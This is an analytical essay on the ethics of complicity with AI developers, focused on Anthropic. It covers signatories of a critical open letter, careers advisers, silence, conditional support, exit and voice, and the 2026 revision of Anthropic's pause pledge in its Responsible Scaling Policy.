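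Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the statement accuses Anthropic of bad conduct and isn't a technical test of its models. A signatory who knows nothing about machine learning can reasonably judge whether the company broke a promise, but a Fields Medal doesn't help anyone judge how likely Claude is to misbehave. Readers who see the list of prizes may not notice the difference. The signatories are also relying on their own good reputations to persuade the public not to be swayed by Anthropic's.

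Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a more hostile reply, describes some of the signatories' own organisations as seeking power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, has proposed a treaty that would put AI chips in declared facilities and monitor their use. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, has proposed giving one international project the sole right to do critical frontier research. These schemes would certainly concentrate power, and people who fear that in a company should fear it in a treaty organisation too. But governments would have to agree to a treaty, whereas nobody outside Anthropic had to agree to its plans. Even if the signatories' organisations do seek power, the same accusation against Anthropic may still be true.

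The critics also have interests. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, has advised Elon Musk's company xAI, and another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded it. If the statement persuades an engineer to turn down Anthropic and join xAI, it may have made the world more dangerous. The signatories can reply that they never recommended a rival, and some clearly don't favour one. Phil Aroneanu signed the statement, and six days earlier his organisation, Irreplaceable, had joined three other groups in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Still, the signatories could have prevented the misunderstanding by adding that none of the other companies is safe either.

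### What does a shared signature endorse?

Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. He signed the MisAnthropic Statement, as did the heads of PauseAI, who want the most powerful systems halted. Constantin quotes Hendrycks as saying that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but all see a danger in a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

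Two people can reject the same thing for opposite reasons. A vegetarian and a butcher might both sign a letter against a supermarket's cheap chicken, the vegetarian because it is cruel and the butcher because it takes his customers, without endorsing each other's view of meat. Likewise, someone who thinks Anthropic is building a dangerous technology and someone who thinks it wants to keep a wonderful one for itself can both truthfully say that it is gathering too much power. Both could probably sign the three sentences only because the sentences contain no demand for a pause or a law.

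A signatory does endorse every claim in the text, though, and this is easy to forget. The statement makes at least six:

- Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI
- it uses its reputation for safety to attract people
- it has quietly weakened its pledges
- it has lobbied for rules that suit it
- it isn't a safe AI company
- it is recklessly trying to gather power

Suppose a professor is 90 per cent sure of each of the six claims in an open letter. If her doubts are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. Her doubts probably overlap, which would make the chance higher, but it can't be above 90 per cent. So someone who agrees with nearly everything in an open letter may have good reason not to sign it, and we can't infer much about her opinion of Anthropic from a missing signature.

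Kutz's own theory makes him and each of his fellow signatories accountable for the whole letter, however little one extra name added, because they acted together and each intended to do a part. That seems right for the letter's contents and for its publication on the eve of the share sale. But the theory doesn't make a signatory who favours a pause accountable for everything Verdon does to speed AI up.

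However, if the letter weakens Anthropic and a more reckless company gains its staff or customers, she will have helped to bring that about and may have to answer for it. A supporter who praises Anthropic may likewise have helped to speed up the race. She can argue in her defense that a false belief that one company is safe is more dangerous than a slightly stronger rival. That may well be true, but it is a lesser-evil justification like the ones supporters use, and she has to weigh the probabilities as they do.

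### Careers advice

A career adviser's words affect the developer more directly than a professor's, because the people who hear them may then apply for a job there. 80,000 Hours has said in its guide that working at a leading AI company could be the best option for some readers but that some of these roles may be very harmful, and it urges people to work out which kind they would be taking. This advice is careful, but the charity also runs a job board, and a job listing contains much less advice than the guide.

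In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps to run the web forum LessWrong, argued that 80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from its job board because the company had behaved too badly for a charity to keep sending it idealistic people. Conor Barnes, who ran the board, said that he had also lost confidence in OpenAI, but that he didn't see a listing as an endorsement of the company. The charity had narrowed its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work, which he still thought worth doing.

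Barnes is right that an adviser can recommend a post without recommending the hospital, since a good nurse may be more useful in a bad hospital than in a good one. But he can't decide by himself what a listing means. When a charity that exists to help people do good lists a vacancy, most readers will assume that the employer is at least acceptable. The charity could check by asking a few hundred users what they think a listing implies. If half of them say it means the company acts responsibly, the charity has been giving them that message, whether or not it intended to.

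The distinction also depends on choosing strictly which jobs to list. A job protecting a dangerous model from theft has an obvious safety purpose. Jobs in product development or IT support, like those critics later found listed for OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly help the company operate. If the adviser recommends a job because it will give the applicant useful experience, he should say so, since she may otherwise think he is claiming that the work itself benefits the world.

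Unlike people who sign letters or give interviews, advisers can ask questions. An adviser can find out whether an applicant thinks the company is safe and correct her if she is wrong. He can also tell her about the criticisms of the company and ask what would make her leave. If she then takes the job understanding the risks, he has contributed to her decision, but not to a mistaken belief behind it.

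### Joining as a signal

People also take investing in a company or working there as a sign of approval. Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly because he didn't want to send that signal. Joe Carlsmith had the same problem when he joined the company, and tried to deal with it by explaining exactly how much he approved.

In his post, he praised the company in comparison with others but took care not to vouch for it as safe.

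Most people who heard about the philosopher's move to Anthropic won't have read his essay. If one in 20 did, the other 19 know only that someone who had spent almost seven years investigating the dangers of AI went to work there. They may reasonably conclude that an expert has examined the company and found it good enough, which is roughly what he took care not to say. He can't be blamed for everything people conclude from a job title, but he can repeat his reservations in talks and interviews, which reach people who will never read a long essay.

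His candour may also make Anthropic more attractive to the next worried recruit, because a company looks unusually open-minded when it hires a man who says the company might help to destroy humanity and lets him publish this. That isn't a reason to be less candid, since the recruit will at least learn what he thinks. But he can't assume that publishing his doubts cancels the approval people see in his taking the job.

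### When silence helps

Silence is harder to judge, because everyone is silent about most things. Thomas Aquinas listed it among nine ways to share in someone else's theft, along with flattering the thief. But he thought that a person who merely failed to speak or intervene had to repay the loss only if he had a duty to act. His example was rulers who let robbers flourish. By the same reasoning, a night watchman who sees a break-in and says nothing is in a different position from a tourist who does the same, though the tourist should probably call the police too.

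Some people have a duty to inform the public. An evaluator does if people rely on it to report what it finds, and so does a person who has praised the company and then changed her mind. If you recommend a babysitter to your neighbours and then learn that he drinks, you have to tell them, not just stop recommending him, because they are acting on what you said before.

CAIS argues in its newsletter that AI safety organisations have criticised Anthropic relatively little, and that fear of losing future funding or careers discourages them. Its supporting claim that Anthropic's leadership is "roughly" the sole funder of the field is hard to accept, because Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn have paid for much of the field's work, and most of the money that Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged hasn't arrived. But people can be afraid of losing money they only hope to get, and the founders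 have pledged $112 billion.

The newsletter also offers an innocent explanation, that most people in the field assume Anthropic is the most responsible developer. People who sincerely believe this aren't hiding anything. No one from METR or Redwood Research was listed on the statement's website when it was published, but groups that investigate AI companies have an ordinary reason to stay out of campaigns against them. We can't tell from a group's silence alone whether it is afraid, impartial or unconvinced.

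A group's silence can mislead people who don't know how willing it is to criticise. Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer is reckless. She believes that a respected safety group would criticise a reckless developer 80 per cent of the time and would never criticise a careful one. She hears no criticism, so she lowers her estimate to 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17 per cent. But if the group is worried about its grants and would criticise a reckless developer only 20 per cent of the time, its silence is much weaker evidence, and her estimate should be 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44 per cent. She is far too reassured, and the group knows about the grant worries that would lead her to revise her estimate.

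In that case the group has contributed to a false belief, and if politicians or recruits act on that belief, it has contributed to the results too. On Lepora and Goodin's account, the group would be complicit if it should have known that people would take its silence for approval and that the developer was doing wrong. How much blame it deserves depends on what it could have achieved by speaking and what it would have lost. A charity with secure funding and a famous director has little excuse for staying silent, while a student with one job offer has more to lose and hardly anyone would draw conclusions from her silence.

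Some people stay silent because a contract requires it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post that is highly critical of Anthropic, alleges that the company gave departing staff severance agreements with secret clauses forbidding them to criticise it, and dropped the practice only after a public outcry over similar clauses at OpenAI. The post also accuses a co-founder of lying when he described the agreements as ambiguous. Someone who accepts money in return for never criticising a company has sold it something useful. If the clause is secret, other people can't allow for it and will take the silence as a good sign. The former employee may have needed the money, but the company doesn't have that excuse.

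A researcher may have good reasons to say nothing in public. She may get a dangerous release delayed by arguing with managers in private, and lose their trust if she goes to a newspaper. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked, Mowshowitz hurried to publish his criticism partly so that Anthropic's employees could ask questions inside the company, which most people can't do. But private pressure justifies a researcher's public silence only if she applies it, and she can easily put off an awkward conversation if nobody else knows she promised to have it.

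Organisations can often avoid misleading people without joining a campaign. An evaluator can announce that it never comments on the companies it tests, and a charity can publish the share of its budget that comes from Anthropic's staff. The journalist would then know not to conclude much from their silence.

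## How does support with conditions work?

A person who gives a developer *conditional support* says in advance that the support will end if the developer breaks a stated condition. For example, a careers adviser might recommend jobs at a developer only for as long as the company lets outsiders test each new model. This is a middle course between backing a company and opposing it. Stating the condition helps people interpret the support, just as a charity's disclosure of its funding helps them interpret its silence.

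The adviser may hope that the company will keep letting testers in so that it doesn't lose the recruits he sends. His condition may also keep him from gradually lowering his standards. A company can change in small steps that are each easy to accept, but he can compare it with the condition he wrote down two years ago and see how much he has accepted since. The condition also limits what he endorses, because "I recommend this company while it lets testers in" is a weaker claim than "I recommend this company".

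Attaching a condition to support doesn't reduce what the supporter contributes while the support lasts. If the company is already doing wrong, an engineer who joins today on his advice helps it as much as one sent by an uncritical admirer. Lepora and Goodin might blame him slightly less, because they consider how easily a person could reverse her contribution. He can change his advice tomorrow, but he can't call back the engineers who have already joined.

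### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or try to change it by speaking up (voice). Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short web summary of the book, gives two reasons for leaving: it ends a person's complicity in what the group does, and it may prompt the group to improve.

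Exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) can strengthen or weaken each other. Being able to leave makes complaints more effective, but also makes people less likely to complain. A restaurant listens to complaints from a regular customer who could eat elsewhere, but if there is a better restaurant next door, she may go there without complaining.

Loyalty stops people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives their complaints time to work. Too much loyalty makes those complaints less effective, because managers can safely ignore an engineer they know will never resign. They will probably listen most carefully to someone who would much rather stay but has a job offer from a university.

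Hirschman also noticed that some organisations are glad to lose their critics. In a passage quoted by Washington Monthly, he wrote that the managers of a "lazy monopoly" may want to provide exits for people "whose voice might be uncomfortable". The article's example is private schools, which drew away the parents who would have pressed hardest for better public ones. An AI company might be relieved when its most worried researcher resigns, especially if she doesn't say what it should change. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, he wrote of "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Gizmodo. He may well be right, but the phrase doesn't identify a decision the company could reverse.

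### When does a threat to leave work?

Suppose a developer has promised to give outside testers a month with each new model before releasing it. Breaking the promise would gain it 5 units of value, but it would lose support worth 20 units if its backers left in response. If managers think there is only a 10 per cent chance that the backers would leave, the expected loss is 2 units (0.1 × 20), so they will break the promise. At 40 per cent the expected loss is 8 units, so they will keep it. The threat to leave works only if managers think the chance is above 25 per cent (5 ÷ 20).

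Managers must also believe that the backers will stay if the company keeps its promise. Suppose managers see a 50 per cent chance that the backers will leave if the company breaks its promise, and a 30 per cent chance that they will leave even if it keeps it. Breaking the promise then adds only 20 percentage points to the chance of losing them, an expected loss of 4, which is less than the gain of 5. So a supporter who finds a new reason to leave every month has little influence, even if losing her would hurt the company.

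A threat to resign if the developer breaks a condition is hard to make believable, because resigning doesn't undo the breach. Suppose resigning would leave an engineer worse off by 3 points, through lost pay and friendships, while staying would leave her worse off by 1, through discomfort. Her managers can work out that she will stay. But if she has publicly promised to resign, embarrassment might make staying worse by another 4 points, and they should expect her to go.

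If the company would lose only 0.02 from her departure, her threat still achieves almost nothing, because even managers who are certain she would leave would lose only one 250th of what they gain by breaking the promise. She may still want a condition to keep herself honest, but she shouldn't expect it to restrain the company. A thousand engineers like her are together worth 20, so managers would have reason to keep the promise if they expected more than 250 of them to leave.

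The company may also be able to replace them. If it could quickly replace half of the thousand, it would lose only 10 if they all left, and the threat would work only if managers thought it more than 50 per cent likely to be carried out. An investor who says that someone else would have supplied her money therefore also admits that she can't achieve much by threatening to withdraw it.

Like the worried investors, engineers could organise a joint pledge, so that nobody has to resign alone. In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped to bring back Sam Altman by threatening to leave together. But their threat was directed at the directors who were supposed to restrain the company, so organised staff won't always make a developer more careful. One critic of Anthropic has suggested that Dario Amodei should tell his employees not to join a similar campaign if the board ever tries to remove him.

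Supporters also need something left to withhold. The worried donor who gave $1 million all at once has no leverage left over the company. If she had pledged $250,000 a year for four years, she could have stopped paying the first time the company broke a promise.

### An Anthropic employee's written lines

Some people set conditions mainly for themselves. In an online argument about Anthropic, an employee who joined in 2021 said he would quit if the company crossed any of the lines he had written down. He is almost certainly Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of its technical staff, who says his views are his own. He wrote some of his lines before he joined, and others when subjects such as the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) came up.

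Some of the lines are hard, meaning he will leave if a particular event happens. Others are soft and depend on his best judgement, though they may limit what he can take into account. For example, he won't count his pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. He didn't want to publish the full list, but he gave four examples without saying which were hard.

| He would quit if | Hard or soft? | What people could dispute |
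|---|---|---|
| He thought Anthropic was bad for the world on balance | Soft | Almost everything, since nobody can measure the company's overall effect |
| Someone abolished the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement | Mostly hard | Whether a replacement was good |
| Anthropic severely or wilfully violated its RSP, or misled the public about it | Between the two | What counts as severe, wilful or misleading |
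| He lost trust in the integrity of its leaders | Soft | Whether he is judging his own bosses fairly |

Another participant doubted that the trust provided meaningful oversight even then. He agreed that it had strong legal powers, but thought Anthropic's leaders had a lot of influence over its board appointments. Hatfield-Dodds replied that the leaders didn't control the appointments, that nobody could take this power from the trust without its approval, and that it received reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before each release. The critic still wanted full-time trustees with their own staff.

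This disagreement matters more now that the founders and employees may be able to outvote the trust. A trust that could never win a vote would still exist, so Hatfield-Dodds's line would not be crossed, even though the protection he cared about would be largely gone.

The critic also asked whether the words "severe or wilful" applied to misleading the public as well as to violating the policy. He thought Anthropic's leaders had somewhat wilfully left a convenient misunderstanding about the RSP uncorrected, though he didn't consider this severe. If the words applied only to violations, even a mild case of misleading the public would count, so by the critic's account Hatfield-Dodds should already have left.

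After Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own, another participant asked Hatfield-Dodds why this wasn't a wilful violation. He answered that updating a policy and violating it are "completely different actions". He then gave examples of serious violations:

- going ahead with a model because it adds little to existing risks, without the approval of the board and the trust
- breaking the policy's commitments about pausing when Anthropic is in the lead
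- knowingly misleading readers of a risk report
- hiding too much of a report from outside reviewers
- retaliating against someone who reports a breach

He also said he thought the new policy was a better response to the situation, because governments had done less than he had hoped and several competitors had made only minimal commitments to safety. He added that this update hadn't crossed any of his other lines, though a bad enough one might have.

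A company under pressure is more likely to rewrite a burdensome rule than to break it openly. Hatfield-Dodds's line about violations doesn't cover rewriting because, as he rightly says, a club doesn't break its rules by voting to change them. He would have to rely on his soft lines, which are the most easily affected by years of working somewhere he likes.

His critics replied that most people had taken the policy to mean that Anthropic wouldn't do certain things, not that it wouldn't do them until it announced a change of mind. If Anthropic knew this and did not correct them, the critics argued, it had misled the public, and misleading the public is on his list. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise its policy, but that people could easily get the impression that it was a binding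 promise. A commenter on the post reported that employees had given that impression in more than a dozen conversations and had told critics to hold the company to the policy.

### Designing a condition

Suppose the careers adviser publishes this: "The company must publish an outside tester's report on its next model by 1 July 2027. If it doesn't, I will remove its jobs from my list within two weeks. A retired regulator and a journalist, neither of whom has ties to the company, will decide whether the report counts." His condition has the features that make conditions useful:

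- a trigger that other people can observe
- a date
- a named response
- publicity
- a judge other than the supporter

Someone who promises support "unless the company becomes reckless" can argue forever about what counts as reckless. A precise trigger is clearer, but outsiders may still find it hard to observe. Most of Hatfield-Dodds's examples are quite specific, yet a donor would rarely find out that managers had retaliated against an employee. A trigger's meaning can also change if it refers to a document that the developer controls. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and less than five months later the company had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Someone who promises to leave if Anthropic violates "the RSP" should say which version she means, or quote the sentences that matter to her.

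A trigger can also discourage a company from looking for danger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research organisation, reports this as one of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy. If Anthropic had declared that a model had reached a higher danger threshold, the old version would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Supporters can create the same problem. If engineers say that they will resign if a test shows that the next model could help someone make a biological weapon, managers have a reason not to run the test. The engineers would do better to promise to resign if the company releases the model without testing it.

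Without a date, a company can always say it is about to do what it promised. When a critic complained that Anthropic's trust had been late in appointing directors, Hatfield-Dodds replied that no appointment had been due by a particular time, and the critic conceded the point. But a company that has a deadline can ask to extend it. If the company asks on 30 June for three more weeks to finish the report, the adviser may reasonably agree, and then find it harder to refuse the next request. He could announce beforehand that he will allow a single one-month extension.

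The response to a broken condition has to be one the supporter will carry out. Saying "I will reconsider my position" commits the supporter to nothing. A threat to resign over any breach can also fail, because an engineer who doesn't want to lose her job over a report that is a week late may persuade herself that the breach doesn't count. She could instead promise to object in writing to a small breach, stop working on the model after a larger one, and resign if the company releases a model that has failed its tests.

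A supporter's condition can deter a company only if the company knows about it. After the RSP changed, a commenter said people had relied on the old commitment in making career decisions. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important plans on that basis. If a hundred engineers had published their conditions when they joined, he would have known who had relied on the commitment.

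But a company that knows where a supporter's lines are can stop just short of them. So Hatfield-Dodds may be sensible to publish only a sample of his, provided someone he trusts has the full list. People who publish their lines are also tempted to choose ones that nobody will ever cross, for example by promising to resign if the company tries to exterminate humanity.

An engineer who judges for herself whether the company has crossed her line has an incentive to decide that it hasn't, as the company did under the old policy, because she would bear the consequences of deciding that it had. She could instead ask a former colleague who owns no shares and has criticised the company before. She probably can't show him confidential documents, so he may not be able to see the evidence. In that case she could ask him whether her explanation for staying would have satisfied her on the day she joined.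 A close friend who knows how much she wants to stay would be a less useful judge.

A condition can have all these features and still fail if the supporter changes it after the company breaks it. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that a company hasn't committed itself to pausing if it "can simply change the commitment any time". Similarly, the adviser doesn't really have a condition if the company releases its model without a report and he then decides that the company's own tests are good enough.

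Sometimes a supporter has good reason to change a condition, perhaps because the test she insisted on has become useless. She can do this fairly by keeping the old version public, explaining the change, and applying the new version only to what the company does afterwards. She can also write exceptions in advance. Karnofsky once suggested that companies' commitments include an escape clause for cases where a rival without similar commitments is close to building more capable models. A supporter could copy that clause, but she should first ask how often it would apply. In a race between several companies, some rival is nearly always close, so her condition might never require her to do anything.

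## Does a broken commitment create a duty to withdraw?

A supporter who set no conditions of her own may still have relied on the conditions the developer set for itself. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally if its safeguards weren't good enough, and some people had joined or recommended the company partly because of that pledge. Whether they should now withdraw depends partly on how Anthropic changed the pledge.

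Suppose the manager of a swimming pool promises parents that he will never open it without a lifeguard. If he opens it with nobody on duty, he breaks the promise. If he writes to parents in March that the pool will open without a lifeguard from June, he announces a revision. If he had promised a lifeguard "unless the other pools in town stop having them", and they do stop, his promise lapses under its own terms.

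Suppose a pool manager promises parents that lifeguards will be on duty. Parents usually have more to complain about if he breaks the promise than if he revises it, because they learn of a breach only after their children have swum, while a revision gives them time to find another pool. But if he can revise the promise whenever lifeguards become expensive, the promise never gave parents much protection, since that is when they need it.

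### Who can release a company from its pledge?

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that promises bind us because of what we owe people whose expectations we deliberately create. Roughly, if you assure someone you will do something, knowing she wants the assurance, you must do it unless she releases you or you have a special justification. Warning her that you won't do it isn't enough. If you promised to drive a friend to hospital on Friday, you can't cancel on Wednesday just because she still has time to book a taxi.

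Scanlon also described two weaker duties that apply even without a promise. We must take care not to give people false expectations that could cause them serious loss. If we have already given them such expectations, we must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning may be enough.

A company's public pledge has no single recipient. Engineers, donors and careers advisers who relied on Anthropic's pledge could each claim that the company owed it to them to keep it. Most of the public had never heard of the pledge, so Anthropic can't have assured them of anything, but they can object to being endangered without having been promised anything.

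An engineer can release the company from what it owes her, but not from what it owes her colleagues or a lawmaker who decided that regulation could wait. Anthropic's board can't release the company either, because it acts for the company, and nobody can release himself from his own promise. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a better stand-in for the public, but under Anthropic's rules the board approves changes to the policy and only has to consult the trust.

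Anthropic can reply that it never promised to keep the policy unchanged. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required it to publish each new version before the changes took effect and to record the differences. Someone who had read those rules could hardly claim that Anthropic had assured her the policy would never change. But many people heard about the policy from Anthropic's staff, who often described it as binding. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". That comes close to admitting that Anthropic failed in Scanlon's duty of care.

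Karnofsky doesn't think weakening a policy is dishonourable in itself. He wants people to judge each change on its merits, and says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected them to treat it as sacred. He is right that rigid rules can become harmful as technology changes. But a pledge is useful mainly because it creates a presumption against changing course. If people judged every change purely on its merits, they couldn't use the pledge to predict what the company would do when they disagreed with it about those merits.

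Anthropic could also have warned people sooner. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, has said that staff could read early discussions of something like the new policy in January 2025. Four months later the company published version 2.2 of the existing policy, which still described it as a public commitment. The discussions don't show that Anthropic had already decided to change the policy, and Thomas says there was no single moment of decision. But an engineer who joined in the summer of 2025 because of the pledge could fairly ask why nobody had mentioned the discussions.

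### The pause pledge before and after

Anthropic first published its RSP in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, and GovAI traces how the exceptions to it grew.

| Version | Anthropic's words on stopping | When it could carry on |
|---|---|---|
| First version, September 2023 | The system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
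| Version 2.2, May 2025 | "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | If a rival reached a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world |
| Version 3.0, February 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about the strictest safeguards | In most cases, unless Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its leading rivals can show strong safety |

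Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will not proceed without a strong argument that it has contained the risk, but this applies only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it can make it too. It also keeps its existing safeguards. GovAI explains that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could lower if rivals' safeguards lagged behind, and now starts from looser ones that it will tighten if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

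The pledge didn't lapse through the exception in version 2.2, because Anthropic didn't rely on it. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". So it revised the pledge before it had to do anything under it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks the company for not waiting to change the policy until just before releasing a model.

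Anthropic had made a smaller change much closer to a deadline. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its third safety level had to stop, and it began applying that level to a model the same month. It recorded the change and gave reasons, including that few employees could steal a model. Even so, a supporter should examine a revision more closely when it is made just before a duty takes effect.

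### Why Anthropic changed it, and what critics say

Anthropic (2026) blamed a combination of three problems. First, its danger thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place, since researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, think that no one can yet protect a model from the most capable state hackers.

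Karnofsky adds that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to meet the matching standards in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the company almost as severely. The pledge was therefore likely to become hard to keep soon. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that commitments are meant to be relied on when conditions are bad.

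GovAI's analysts reacted badly to the change at first but later became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the exception when the time came, or drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the third because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also value the new Risk Reports, in which the company must explain why it is going ahead.

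But GovAI's comparison leaves out a merit of the exception. To use it, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to act. GovAI itself doubts that a Risk Report will cause as much alarm as a pause would have.

Anthropic's harshest critics mostly don't think it should pause just because it said it would. Oliver Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he also thinks Anthropic was wrong to publish it, and that people should hold the company accountable. He points to a conversation in which Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that the critic can't have read the policy. Hubinger replies that he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

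Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Anthropic and its staff used the pledge's apparent firmness to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments might have passed stricter laws. Thomas accepts that the policy played some part in recruitment, and counts himself among the employees who behaved poorly. He disputes the point about laws because he thinks the policy was meant to make regulation easier.

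### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its existing computing power to its Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never gave it close to the promised share. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team.

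If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI broke its commitment, even though the four years don't end until July 2027. A father who promises to pay for four years of university, then cancels his daughter's place after the first, can't defend himself by saying that the four years aren't up. Outsiders learned of the apparent breach only because people left the company or talked to reporters. Anthropic dropped a more important pledge, but it said so publicly. OpenAI's supporters had more reason to feel deceived, because they had no chance to reconsider while the company was failing to keep its word.

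### Reasons to withdraw

A broken commitment is evidence about how the company will behave next time. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Anthropic is the kind of company that keeps costly safety commitments. She thinks such a company would have had a 20 per cent chance of dropping the pause pledge, because the pledge may have been flawed, and that an unreliable company would have had an 80 per cent chance. Once the pledge is dropped, her estimate that Anthropic is reliable should fall to 0.14 ÷ 0.38, or about 37 per cent.

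She might also count an earlier reversal. Ruben Bloom, quoted by Mowshowitz, says he was told in 2022 that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that when this changed, the RSP became the reason to trust the company. Staff dispute that the earlier statement was a commitment. If the donor still treats this reversal as equally strong evidence, her estimate falls to about 13 per cent. GovAI's analysts already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they learned less from the change.

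Losing trust in the company is a strong reason to withdraw for people whose support depends on trusting it, such as endorsers and donors who let the company spend their money as it likes. It is a weaker reason for a safety researcher, who, like a health inspector, can do the job without that trust.

Scanlon holds that only consent releases someone from a promise, and staying isn't the same as consenting. On his account, then, a supporter doesn't ratify the change just by staying, though some critics would say she does. A tenant who keeps paying rent after the landlord fails to mend the roof hasn't agreed to live with the leak, especially if she keeps complaining about it. An employee who stays and says nothing is easier to mistake for someone who consents. One who still tells recruits that Anthropic will stop when its safeguards fall behind does something worse than ratify the change, because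 she repeats an assurance she knows no longer holds.

A supporter who threatened to leave if Anthropic dropped its pledge has an additional reason to go that other supporters don't have. If she stays, managers will discount her next threat, and she may need it for something more serious.

The most serious argument for a duty to withdraw applies to supporters whose original justification depended on the pledge. Mowshowitz writes that many people worried about AI saw such policies as a "de facto compromise", under which companies could go ahead because they had agreed when to stop. An engineer who joined Anthropic in 2024 on that basis no longer has the reason that made the job acceptable to her.

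She may find another reason to stay, such as the value of the Risk Reports, or an argument like Thomas's that the new policy is better. But she should ask whether she would have joined for that reason in 2024, since a justification that appears just when she needs one deserves some suspicion. She needn't resign immediately. It seems reasonable to spend a few months looking for a reason that would have persuaded her before she had a salary and friends there, and to leave if she can't find one.

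### Reasons to stay

Anthropic's defenders can say that circumstances changed. The researcher known as davidad argues that voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement, and that racing is now the right move. Changed circumstances can excuse a broken commitment, but Anthropic had foreseen this change, since it wrote an exception for reckless rivals into the first version of its policy. Karnofsky himself says that the poor prospects for regulation were already known. GovAI adds that a company that thinks only regulation can solve the problem should be pushing harder for it.

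So changed circumstances don't excuse the pledge very well, but they may still show that keeping it would be a mistake. If you promise to let your son drive home from a party and he gets drunk, you should break the promise, though you might still owe him a taxi home. Similarly, Anthropic may have been right to drop the pledge but still owe something to the people who relied on it, such as an apology and a frank account of who knew what.

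Defenders also warn that rivals will gain if supporters leave. One engineer's resignation will hardly affect the race unless she joins a rival. If hundreds left together, Anthropic might fall behind, but it might also restore the pledge in order to keep them. The warning also applies at every stage of the race. As the journalist Garrison Lovely put it, once you have decided that the race is better with you in it, you can never decide not to race. A supporter who accepts this warning should be able to describe a situation in which she would no longer accept it.

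### The aid agencies that left

People who stay often say that they would lose their influence if they left. Aid agencies divided over this in 1994, in the camps where organisers of the Rwandan genocide lived among the refugees. More than a million Rwandans had fled to eastern Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, and hundreds of thousands more to Tanzania. Former officials and militiamen controlled much of the food in the camps, exaggerated the number of refugees to get more of it, and threatened or killed people who wanted to go home. In November a group of agencies warned that they might have to leave if nobody made the camps safe, but most of them stayed.

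The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left. Its staff argued that the emergency had ended with the cholera epidemic, which killed tens of thousands in the summer, and that their aid was now strengthening killers who were preparing for another war. The Belgian and Dutch sections stayed into 1995. They thought they could press for change better from inside, and that patients shouldn't suffer for the militias' crimes.

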